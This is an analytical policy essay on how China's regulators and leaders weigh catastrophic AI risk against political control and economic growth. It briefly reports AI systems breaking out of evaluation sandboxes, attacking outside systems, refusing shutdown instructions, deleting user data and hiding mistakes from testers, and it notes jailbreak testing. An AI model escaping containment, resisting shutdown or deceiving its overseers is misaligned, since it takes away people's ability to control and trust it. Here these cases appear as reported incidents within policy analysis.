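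The phrase also covers much that isn't catastrophic. Much of the official interest in agents began as OpenClaw, the "Lobster" tool in Chen Yixin's article, spread through Chinese companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or core production data. Zhang and colleagues call this a limited but real case of an AI system departing from what its user wanted. Central regulators restricted the tool in state firms and agencies, citing data security. An agent that wipes a server has escaped direction, but rules written for that case might not cover an agent that hides from its developer.

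The guidelines also promote the industry. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls this the familiar "dual-track playbook" of pursuing faster development and stronger security together. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that just over two weeks earlier Beijing had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents. China Policy takes this as a sign that the government now sees agents as a strategically sensitive industry.

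On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, described a much more serious problem, calling for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of sandboxes (the sealed environments where developers test them), get round safety limits and attack real systems outside. Models had just done all of these things. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the model repository Hugging Face during an evaluation, and in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Wang's warning was not about content or public opinion, although on the Party-first view the CAC instinctively returns to those two concerns.

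### The industry ministry's benchmark

MIIT had meanwhile started work on a test that looks much more like the old system. In July 2026 one of its research centres began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for AI models, because it thought existing frameworks couldn't meet complex governance needs. Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, the national standard for generative AI, so the centre probably took its list from there.

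Chen's report names no risk from weapons or loss of control, and neither is among the standard's 31 risks. The closest item is a set of stress tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. These tests could help against misuse, since a model that resists jailbreaks is harder to use for advice on weapons. Joining the project is voluntary for companies, and the notice doesn't require a good score for release.

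This notice and the CAC-linked report on superintelligence appeared only two months apart, so the difference between them probably reflects a difference between offices rather than a change in national policy. Some offices probably consider catastrophic risk while others hardly do, and a developer's experience will depend on which office writes the test.

### AI in emergency planning

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 is a different kind of evidence, because the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it and officials have to follow it. Zhang and colleagues found that it lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. They conclude that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risk.

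The plan is good evidence that Beijing expects AI to cause emergencies, but only modest evidence that it expects them to kill on a mass scale. It lists AI among the risks officials should watch, but it also lists data breaches and doesn't say how bad an AI emergency might be. The paper also sets a lower bar for catastrophe than mass death. Following the top tier in China's plan for natural disasters, it counts dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage as catastrophic, so a failed AI system at a chemical plant could qualify.

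TC260 has turned the idea into instructions for companies. Its emergency guidelines for generative AI services, drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025, follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law:

1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

The guidelines sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden backdoors, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They call on the service provider to act, but they too are guidance, not binding rules. Monitoring prompts and answers would catch a user who asks for help with a virus, but not a model that misbehaves in the laboratory before it is offered as a service.

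### Adding frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, propose using frontier safety policies, a tool from Western AI companies, for the first two phases. A frontier safety policy is a developer's written promise about what it will do if its models become dangerous. The developer names the capabilities that would worry it, says how it will test for them, sets a threshold for each and commits to a safeguard for each threshold. A company might promise that once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will guard the model's weights more closely and won't deploy the model until its filters work.

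The promise prepares for an emergency, and the repeated tests give early warning of one. The authors compare this to a fire-resistant building code, which they find more useful here than a fire escape. They would add it to the registration Chinese developers already go through. Providers would have to submit a safety policy with several thresholds above the current model's level, and the tests would cover catastrophic capabilities in addition to the 31 risks.

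Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, already publishes a suite of tests for frontier AI risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated them in February. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One of the red lines is making it easier for people to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to run the Shanghai tests and report the results, but they leave open whether the state or the developer should set the thresholds.

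The main things they find missing are obligation and disclosure. Current rules address content and ordinary security harms, and no regulator requires tests for catastrophic harms. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai, promised at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. None has done so, although five of the 17 other signatories have also broken that promise. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but did not publish the results. The authors doubt that voluntary promises last in any country, and cite the American developer Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

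They acknowledge that their scheme works only for dangers that someone has thought of and can measure, relies partly on companies auditing themselves, and adds little to the response and recovery phases. Tying the policy to registration also leaves out models that a company uses only in-house, so the policy would be more useful if companies had to have one from the start of training.

### Guidance without penalties

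The obvious objection to this evidence is that hardly any of the documents bind companies. No company pays a fine for ignoring the Framework, the frontier risk report or the MIIT benchmark. The agent guidelines set tasks but no measure of success. The national standard, by contrast, limits how many bad answers a chatbot may give about socialist values. A ranking based on what regulators can enforce would put catastrophic risk well down the list. Zhang and colleagues concede that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents.

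Companies also help write the guidance. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and Ant Group are among the drafters of TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide on using AI safely, along with state research centres and the emergency ministry's data centre. The companies' engineers know what is feasible, which makes the guidance more practical, but the companies are unlikely to agree voluntarily to a threshold that their next model would cross.

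Defenders reply that this is how Chinese regulation normally begins. Regulators publish guidance, watch how companies cope, turn what works into a standard and write law last. The scholars Zeng, Liang and Zhang, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, call the first stage "soft law first". Labelling of AI-generated content fits the pattern quite well. The 2024 Framework called for labelling standards, and binding rules were in force a year later. This was an easy case, though, because the CAC had already required watermarks on AI-generated video in 2022 and mostly needed to make companies comply.

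The February 2024 technical document behind GB/T 45654 is a harder case because it covered both ordinary and catastrophic risks. When TC260 issued the national standard in April 2025, it kept the document's 31 risks but left out the advice on self-replication, malware and weapons, which the standard's first draft had already omitted.

The defenders are right that guidance quickly turns into standards, but the standard left out the part that matters for catastrophic risk. A standard needs requirements that a tester can check, and in early 2024 the committee had question banks for politics and discrimination but no agreed test for self-replication. It may have moved such dangers to the Framework, which came out that September, until a test existed. It's also possible that the drafters thought these dangers too speculative to burden companies with. The public record doesn't show which explanation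 is correct.

The lack of tests is a much weaker excuse in 2026. In addition to the Shanghai suite, there is a late-2025 evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, which examined 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from the models. That rate measures a dangerous capability, and a regulator could now set a limit on it.

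Agents will probably be the next test of the defenders' reply. TC260 made agent safety one of its six standardisation priorities for 2026, and a committee report has since proposed eight new standards. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says that six of them, including one on security testing, have priority for the next one to two years. The Standard reports that China has also started to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world. Companies would have to meet it, whereas GB/T 45654 is formally only a recommended standard. The drafters of version 3.0 have already studied models that refused to shut down, so they could start by requiring agents to stop when told to and barring any that fail from the market.

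## The view that development comes first

A standards committee is working on safety rules for AI agents, but much of the Chinese state is working to spread their use. In its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called AI Plus, the State Council (2025) set a target for agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it set no figure for safety. On one view, targets like these show that officials put growth and technological self-reliance ahead of both content control and catastrophic risk.

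Few specialists hold this view without qualification. Rebecca Arcesati comes close in her 2024 commentary with Creemers, where she writes that China's government treats AI as a key means of transforming the economy and competing abroad. But she also describes security and development as reinforcing each other and competing at the same time. Chen Xiangyang, the researcher tied to the Ministry of State Security, complains that officials habitually put development first. Xiaomeng Lu, a director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, applies the view mainly to the past. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, she argues that leaders gave low priority to the safety of the underlying models while those models lagged behind American ones.

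The view that development comes first can be right even if China's leaders care about danger. In its strongest form, the view is that they have defined danger so that rapid development counts as protection against it.

### How lagging became a security threat

The reasoning has five steps:

1. Strong states use their technology to put pressure on weaker ones.
2. AI will decide much of a country's economic and military strength.
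3. A country that falls behind in AI is therefore easier to coerce.
4. Closing the gap is therefore a task for national security policy.
5. Anything that slows Chinese developers keeps the gap open, so it has a security cost.

This shifts the burden of proof to officials who want to delay a model. Those who want to release it can now argue on security grounds too, and they have better evidence, because American chip controls are already in force, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI system kill on a mass scale. Lagging is also relative, so China can never develop enough to relax. A Chinese company can double its models' abilities and still fall behind if an American rival triples its own.

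Most of these steps appear in official texts. The Chinese readout of the Politburo's April 2025 study session admits weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, tells officials to face the gap and redouble their efforts, and speaks of seizing the lead (占领先机). *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy timeline from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), presents Xi's call at that session for independent hardware and software as a response to export controls. But the sentence about the gap also calls for better supervision of AI, so the readout does not go as far as the fifth step.

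Party-linked writers go a little further. Lau (2025), in a digest prepared with the consultancy China Policy, summarises an argument by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that fading hegemonic powers have turned trade policy into a weapon. Chen argues that China must boost development to withstand the shocks, while also securing politics and ideology. Tang Junfeng, of the National Defence University, counts American unilateralism and protectionism among the shocks that make institutional collapse a constant threat. An official who combined these arguments with the white paper's claim that not developing is the greatest insecurity would have nearly everything needed to oppose a slowdown on security grounds. However, these writers are discussing development in general, and none of them argues that a particular model should skip a safety test.

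Foreign restrictions make the argument more persuasive. In June 2023 SecurityWeek reported that China's security industry saw the United States as a bigger threat than AI. At the time, Wang Yi, China's top foreign affairs official, was demanding that Washington "abandon suppression of China's technological development". Three years later AP described American-led restrictions as spurring China to build its own know-how. Each new control is further evidence for the argument's first step, so measures meant to slow Chinese AI probably strengthen the officials in Beijing who would oppose slowing it for safety.

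The weak point is the fifth step, which treats every delay as falling behind. A country can spend two months testing a model and remain close to the frontier, and that delay isn't comparable to a ten-year embargo. The argument should also be weaker when rivals slow down, so officials who sincerely believe it should be more willing to accept limits on both countries than limits on China alone. According to AP, Beijing and Washington agreed to a dialogue on AI development and governance after Donald Trump's visit in May 2026. That is consistent with this prediction, but agreeing to talk doesn't commit either country to limits.

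### What AI Plus asks officials to do

AI Plus covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. It then lists eight supporting measures, on models, data, computing power, applications, open source, talent, funding and law, and finally safety. The safety paragraph makes up 3–4% of the English translation. It names opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, but doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. It also repeats the familiar call for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

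The word count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a programme for spreading AI will naturally be mostly about spreading AI, just as the AI Safety Governance Framework is mostly about risk. The targets are more informative because the State Council addressed them to every province and ministry, with the NDRC as coordinator. The document doesn't define the penetration rate, so local governments have some freedom in how they count. But an official who misses a numerical target has to explain why, and AI Plus puts no such pressure on an official whose safety monitoring is poor.

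Local governments have already raised the figures. Chongqing's December 2025 plan aims for more than 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and more than 80% in 2027. A month later Xi, who was concerned about waste in five-year planning generally, criticised localities that blindly follow fashions and add to targets at each level of government.

Other parts of the state have similar instructions:

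- **State firms.** In February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, who heads the regulator of central state-owned enterprises, told them to act as key providers of AI computing power and to promote AI across the economy, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).
- **Factories.** MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) lists eight authoring bodies, and one of them is the CAC, the content regulator. In CSET's translation, the goals include 1,000 benchmark enterprises and a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, followed by better safety and security governance.
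- **Schools.** Five agencies issued an AI plan for education in April 2026. Safety is the last of its 16 items. The plan also asks for large models that teach ideology and politics, so here the Party's control of ideas gives officials another reason to build AI.

The text of the manufacturing plan supports two readings of the CAC's part in it. The growth ministries may have enlisted the regulator in their programme, or the regulator may have gained influence over it.

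Inclusion in AI Plus doesn't protect a product from regulation, though. The programme encourages AI for companionship and emotional comfort, but the companion-chatbot rules that Sacks describes followed within a year.

All this is better evidence about ordinary risks than about catastrophic ones, because a government could strongly favor AI adoption and still be strict with its most capable models.

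### How the generative AI rules softened in 2023

The rules on generative AI are a better test of whether growth outranks content control, because regulators revised them in public. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, then relaxed several requirements considerably in the final Measures, which it issued that July with the ministries for planning, industry and science.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final Measures, July 2023 |
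|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Unacceptable output found in use | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no retraining deadline |
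| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Include a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fine of their own; existing laws apply |

The final text also added the exemption for developers who offer no service to the public, and a principle of giving equal weight to development and security.

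No language model in 2023 could avoid false statements entirely, so the draft's accuracy requirement would have stopped companies from launching anything if the CAC had enforced it literally. The agencies relaxed that requirement and the draft's deadlines, which is evidence for the view that development comes first. But they kept the draft's requirement to respect core socialist values in the final Measures.

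Companies then showed that they could meet those core requirements. In August 2023 the CAC approved Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models, which MERICS takes as a sign that censorship wasn't an insurmountable obstacle. This makes it harder to tell whether leaders put growth or political control first. If developers can satisfy the censors with filters and some extra training, leaders can have both without having to show which they would give up.

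Pressure to relax the accuracy rules further has continued. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, said in March 2025 that regulators should tolerate hallucinations to some degree. According to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025), he called the development of large models vitally important and didn't want their creativity restricted simply for the sake of accuracy. His request comes from industry and concerns factual mistakes, not political ones.

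Catastrophic risk wasn't part of this bargain, so the easing doesn't show how a required test for dangerous capabilities would have fared.

### What Xi said in January 2026

On 20 January 2026, Xi addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post, reports that he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the industrial revolution. He also urged officials to break technological bottlenecks through a "whole-of-nation" approach. If AI is changing the world as steam power did, missing it could leave China as weak as it was in the nineteenth century, when industrial powers defeated it. The memory of those defeats gives the argument against falling behind much of its emotional force.

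Xi may not have used the phrase, which doesn't appear in the text of the speech that *Qiushi* printed that spring. In that text, he says that AI is advancing ever faster and changing how people produce, live, study and work. In the same sentence he adds that it brings "latent hazards" (潜在隐患), so officials must seize the opportunity and also strengthen governance to avoid risk. Party editors revise speeches before publication, so he may have said both the phrase and the printed words. But the printed version is the one cadres study, and it is more cautious than the headlines.

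The printed speech still gives industry the most prominent place. Xi says a modern industrial system is the first task in the new five-year plan and that the drafters thought carefully before putting it there. Trivium China's *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026) concludes that manufacturing is the plan's overarching goal. National security gets two sentences, and in the first Xi calls security the precondition of development. This brevity may not mean that he ranks security below development, because he had told his audience that he had already said a good deal about coordinating the two and would now take up other matters.

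His warning against rushing in all at once, like the one in the 2024 study book, is about wasted investment, not safety. Tom's Hardware reports that China already has underused data centres.

The Politburo used a similar order in April 2026. Its meeting on the economy called for full implementation of AI Plus, then for new forms of the intelligent economy, and then for better AI governance.

### Open models and Schaefer's forecast

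State support for open models is probably the best evidence that development outranks catastrophic risk in particular. A company can't take back a model once its weights are public, so a government mainly worried about misuse would at least hesitate to support open release. AI Plus directs officials to promote a "thriving" open-source ecosystem and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to it.

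The policy has been very successful by its own standards. In January 2026 the *Guiyang Evening News* reported that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the Shanghai conference that July and said its 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, would make it the world's largest open-source model. According to AP, users find Chinese models appealing and often cheaper than American ones, especially in developing countries.

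Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, explains in the DigiChina forum why many people had expected China's open-source releases to end. Training a frontier model is expensive, so companies are tempted to keep it closed and charge for it, and releasing a more powerful model carries more risk. In her reading, Xi's speech showed that China isn't ready to give up open source yet, despite the safety concerns. Beijing treats its own dependence on other countries as a security risk, and she thinks it sees a once-in-a-generation chance to make them dependent on Chinese technology.

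But Schaefer also expects tighter regulation, most likely with more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers may put out. The NDRC's November 2026 announcement has so far matched both parts of her forecast, with its plans for life-cycle safety standards and continued encouragement of open development.

The two halves are compatible as long as models pass the new tests. They would conflict if a flagship model failed, because that is the model China would most want the world to adopt. If officials let the company publish the weights anyway, the tests would be a formality.

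### Lu's explanation, and her doubt

Lu suggests why the priority might be changing. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision-makers saw the safety of foundation models as a distant concern. They thought sophisticated regulation of applications was enough, and existential risk seemed less imminent and less material to them than some Western researchers claimed. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Beijing's language on safety has become more forward-looking.

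Lu's evidence is mostly about where safety appears in leaders' remarks. It used to come at the end, or get a perfunctory mention alongside other governance topics. In Shanghai, Xi gave prominence to "inherent and secondary" risks and the need for early warning. He had also given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. She calls this a subtle but meaningful shift.

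Two motives could explain the shift. The first is exposure. A country has little to fear from its best models when they can barely write code, but more when they can attack a network. The second, which Lu stresses more, is reputation. A country that wants to lead globally has to engage with fears that others share. More than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state have signed a call for binding red lines on AI, and Lu thinks China has a growing incentive to show such people that it understands their concerns, particularly in markets where it hopes to win users. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic" and whether action will follow. She notes that China currently puts only modest requirements on foundation models.

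Catching up could also work against safety. A country two years behind loses little by testing for another month, because it wouldn't have taken the lead anyway, but one that is almost level may see that month as the difference between leading and following. Lu's account explains why leaders would start to think about dangerous models at this point, but they may also have more to lose by acting on that concern than before.

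### Telling concern from positioning

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025) of Tsinghua University argues that defining AI risk has itself become a field of international competition. She writes that American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley an essential partner, while China's talk of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. She adds that risks can be real however people frame them. Beijing can therefore gain from talking about safety and still be sincerely worried.

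Strong calls for caution in China don't settle the matter either. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should be the top priority in developing superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English, with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's own. The article shows that a prominent scientist can argue in state media for putting safety first, but it doesn't commit any ministry to that position.

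Actions that require some sacrifice and win no praise abroad would be better evidence of sincere concern. Arcesati, also writing for DigiChina, suggests watching whether speeches like Xi's lead to faster technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. Funding research on problems such as detecting deception in models would be stronger evidence than tighter regulation, which could equally serve censorship. Requiring tests on models that a company uses only in-house would also suggest sincerity, because foreign customers never see those models. So would holding back a flagship model after it failed a test while an American competitor went ahead.

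Restrictions on open models will be harder to interpret. Arcesati noted in July 2026 that possible limits on access to Chinese models might reflect worry about dangerous systems or about leaking know-how, and the export proposal of October 2026 raises the same question. A restriction's design would help show which worry is behind it. A rule that keeps a model from foreigners but lets any company in China download it protects a commercial and strategic asset, while a rule meant to prevent catastrophe would also cover Chinese users and would depend on how much harm people could do with the model.

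## What "control" means, and how to read the order of priorities

When China's Commerce Ministry proposed new export limits on AI in October 2026, a spokesperson said they would ensure "the safety and controllability" of the technology and keep AI "under human control" (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The statement could reflect a fear of runaway AI or a desire to keep China's best models from foreign rivals.

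The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), allows both readings. Rebecca Arcesati points out in DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai conference that it has run through Chinese AI policy for years with widely varying meanings. Four of them matter here:

- Human oversight: people can direct, correct and stop the system. It fails when an agent ignores an order to stop.
- Political control: the Party decides what the system may tell the public. It fails when a chatbot criticises the leadership.
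- Cybersecurity: only the rightful operator can get into the system. It fails when a hacker hijacks an agent or plants a backdoor.
- Domestic supply: China can build and run the system without foreign parts. It fails when a supplier abroad stops selling chips.

A model can meet three of these standards and fail the fourth. For example, three different offices could honestly call a model controllable because it runs on Chinese chips, resists hackers and never departs from the official line on Taiwan, even if it hides its mistakes from its testers.

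The longer phrases are more precise. "Autonomously controllable" (自主可控), which Xi used in April 2025, refers to supply, and "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), from his July 2026 speech, refers to oversight. "Secure and controllable" (安全可控) is harder to interpret because it can have any of the four meanings. TC260 made it part of the guiding principle of the third AI Safety Governance Framework, so the principle alone doesn't show which kind of control the committee put first.

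Political control and human oversight also overlap in practice. In a note to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the national standard GB/T 45654, the translators explain that they mostly rendered *anquan* as "safety" because the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. By that logic, a chatbot's unplanned criticism of the Party counts as an accident. An engineer can train a model to refuse such topics and truthfully report that it is now easier to control, but that training doesn't show whether the model would stop when told to.

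### Loss of control in Xi's two speeches

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". Xinhua's readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), mentions danger only in general terms, with Xi telling officials to "guard against related risks". Anyone who relied on the readout would have concluded that Xi hadn't raised loss of control.

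In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, the version that the Party journal *Qiushi* printed about four months later, Xi (2026) makes five points, the fifth of which is about governance. In the full Chinese text, he calls for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that officials can deal in advance with new risks such as "technology out of control, ethical lapses and data abuse" (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用).

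It isn't clear that Xi was thinking of AI. He had just listed quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines). An engineered organism that escaped from a factory would also be technology out of control. The phrase comes late in a speech about seizing the high ground in technology. In the same speech, Xi calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs and a climate that tolerates failure.

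In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi applied the term 失控 ("loss of control") to AI. The term appears once in the Chinese text, in a remark that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs left out of its English summary. Arcesati calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

The Chinese sentence is also a little stronger than the English one. The official translation has China "constantly refine" its measures as AI advances at a staggering speed. In Chinese, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly officials must improve the measures against loss of control (越是……越要, "the more, the more"). An official could cite that sentence to argue that a sudden jump in capability calls for new safeguards immediately.

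Twice, the full speech included the phrase but the shorter official readout omitted it. A phrase missing from a readout is therefore poor evidence that a leader avoided the subject, and most of what outsiders know about Xi's views on AI comes from readouts.

### Arcesati's doubt

Arcesati thinks 失控 in the July speech probably refers to AI systems that go wrong. In her view, neither the speech nor other policy signals make clear that China's leaders worry about alignment risk as the international safety community understands it, which is the danger that a capable system pursues goals its developers never intended.

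Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks is the one sign she sees that they might. It could mean that he worries about flaws in the models' design and about systems that behave unpredictably. But since TC260 later extended "inherent" to cover foreign export controls, Xi's use of the word is weak evidence of concern about alignment.

Arcesati finds another clue in a *Qiushi* essay that she says was published the day before the speech. She is probably referring to Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), roughly "Let technology always be a tool of humans", which is dated 15 July. Wen Ping is a pen name the journal uses for commentary. The essay is about people who give up their own judgement and defer to algorithms, workers who become appendages of data labelling, and a public that can no longer tell real images from fake ones. Wen writes that the deeper danger comes when AI decides who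 gets information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people cannot understand or question how it works.

These harms don't require a malfunction. A recommendation algorithm that does exactly what its owner wants can still weaken its users' judgement, and perfect alignment with the owner wouldn't help them. Wen proposes laws, ethics reviews, corporate accountability and public education, which suit that problem but would do much less about a model that resists shutdown. Following Marx, Wen also insists that AI remains an extension of human intellect, however complex it becomes, and so has little reason to think about systems with aims of their own.

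Xi may share some of this outlook. He said in Shanghai that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity", just before turning to inherent and secondary risks. Other Chinese writers use the term 失控 for both dangers. An article on AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀, June 2026) describes long-term loss of control as AI weakening human autonomy, or even coming to dominate humans.

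The contrast with Western concerns is only partial. Some Western researchers also fear that people will hand over decisions to AI little by little until they can't take them back, which they call gradual disempowerment. Even if no machine ever rebelled, AI that allocated resources and couldn't be overruled would mean a lasting loss of human control, and so a catastrophic risk in the sense used here.

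Arcesati wrote in July, before the CAC-linked report on superintelligence and the third Framework's case studies of models that did not shut down when instructed to. Those documents make it hard to doubt that some officials and experts understand alignment risk. But her doubt was about the leaders, and the evidence about them has changed much less.

### Who is in charge of what

In the January speech, Xi warned against scattered effort and 政出多门, literally "policies issuing from many gates". He wanted stronger central Party leadership and better coordination between ministries. The phrase fairly describes the problem in AI policy, where at least eight central bodies have a role.

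| Body | Its main work on AI | What it could do about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Reviews public chatbots; oversees content and data; guides TC260 | Add dangerous capabilities to its reviews |
| NDRC | Plans growth; coordinates AI Plus; is preparing life-cycle safety standards | Make companies disclose incidents |
| MIIT | Promotes the industry; one of its centres is building a safety benchmark | Set technical tests for developers |
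| Ministry of Science and Technology | Supports research; helped to draft the export proposal | Fund work on keeping systems under control |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports | Stop the transfer of dangerous models abroad |
| Ministry of State Security | Pursues spies and subversion | Investigate foreign misuse and theft |
| Ministry of Public Security | Pursues crime | Investigate people who misuse a model |
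| Ministry of Emergency Management | Handles disasters and industrial accidents | Help to run the response |

Each of them could help, but none has a mandate for the whole problem. The gap is widest for a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory, where there is no content to censor, export to license or criminal to arrest. The NDRC's life-cycle standards could fill that gap, since they would begin at the development stage. According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, an NDRC official said in November 2026 that China intends to embed security measures during development. The NDRC, a planning ministry whose first job is growth, would then be best placed to regulate runaway systems.

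The specialist AI safety bodies know more about the danger but have less power. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions and represents Chinese expertise abroad. Shanghai AI Laboratory writes tests, and the institute that Beijing's city government set up in 2024 does research. None of them can stop a company from releasing a model.

China's leaders can hear about dangerous AI capabilities from someone whose institute has measured them, though the institute can't act on what it finds. Yu Xiaohui, who lectured at the Politburo's January session, is from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which rated two Chinese code-writing models high risk. His subject was future industries, and it isn't clear from the public account whether he discussed those results.

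### Four ways to measure rank

Analysts who rank Beijing's concerns generally rely on one of four kinds of evidence. In the table, economic risk means lost growth and technological dependence.

| Measure | Political risk | Economic risk | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in doctrine | The "root" of national security; first of the 20 fields | The "foundation"; development is also the "primary task" | No field of its own; it comes under AI, the nineteenth field |
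| Legal force | Binding rules on what chatbots may say, with a detailed test | Plans and targets that bind officials; export rules that bind firms | An emergency plan that binds officials; mostly guidance for firms |
| Ministry in charge | CAC for content, Ministry of State Security for subversion | NDRC, with the ministries for industry, science and commerce | None; several bodies share it |
| Penalty or resources | Refused registration, suspension, fines | Adoption targets, procurement, tax policy, state finance | No dedicated penalty; some public research institutes |

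Political risk ranks first on the first two measures. It also has the clearest owner, although there are more economic ministries. Economic risk ranks first on resources, and catastrophic risk ranks third on all four measures.

Like the other measures, the order in doctrine has a weakness. It changes slowly because drafters copy old formulas and add new fields near the end, so a risk that leaders discovered last year couldn't be high on the list. Even so, the order sometimes carries over into practical rules. According to Colville's explainer on the draft export limits, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, "core data" means data whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy, or social order and the public interest. Politics comes first there too, although the drafters may have taken the definition from existing data rules.

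Whether a rule has legal force depends on the regulator's experience as well as its priorities, and the CAC had far more experience with content than with self-replicating models. A rule can also be weak in practice. In its introduction to the translated standard, CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release new models.

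The ministry in charge is the most ambiguous of the four. Several ministries may share a risk because none of them wants it, or because it is too important to leave to one. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, set up a coordination mechanism that includes the health, agriculture, science and foreign ministries and the military, and few would read that as indifference. No law has created a similar mechanism for catastrophic AI risk, which suggests that it has a lower priority.

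Ranking risks by the resources devoted to them exaggerates the priority of economic risk. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, while a good set of tests for dangerous capabilities costs a small fraction of that, so a government could take catastrophe very seriously and still spend most of its AI budget on growth. Ranking risks by penalties has a different bias, since penalties tend to follow harms that have already happened.

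All four measures put catastrophic risk third, and because they go wrong in different ways, their agreement is evidence for that ranking. But they all record what the bureaucracy has finished, so they would be slow to show a change in official thinking in the second half of 2026. Colville reports that the draft export bans cover AI with a high success rate at escaping sandboxes or replicating itself. If the ministries adopt that wording, a binding rule will define loss of control by what a model can do, but only for exports.

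### Counting words

Systematic text analysis should be less open to selective quotation, and researchers have tried it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed official AI policy texts of 2023 to 2025 from China, the European Union and the United States. The sample runs from legislation to strategic documents such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program split the Chinese texts into words with the help of a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms, then linked terms that occurred close together, within a window of 15 words, more often than chance would predict. (It kept some links between key terms simply because they were frequent.)

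In the resulting Chinese network, *anquan* is linked to about 29% of the other terms, the highest share of any term. "AI" is linked to about 25% and "model" to 22%. A second score gives more weight to terms whose neighbours are well connected. The top four terms on this score all concern content and its labelling, and "service provider" is fifth. Guo and Zhang interpret this second group as showing where the state actually exercises its power. They had predicted that Chinese texts would associate *anquan* with social stability, and its closest neighbour is 稳定, "stability".

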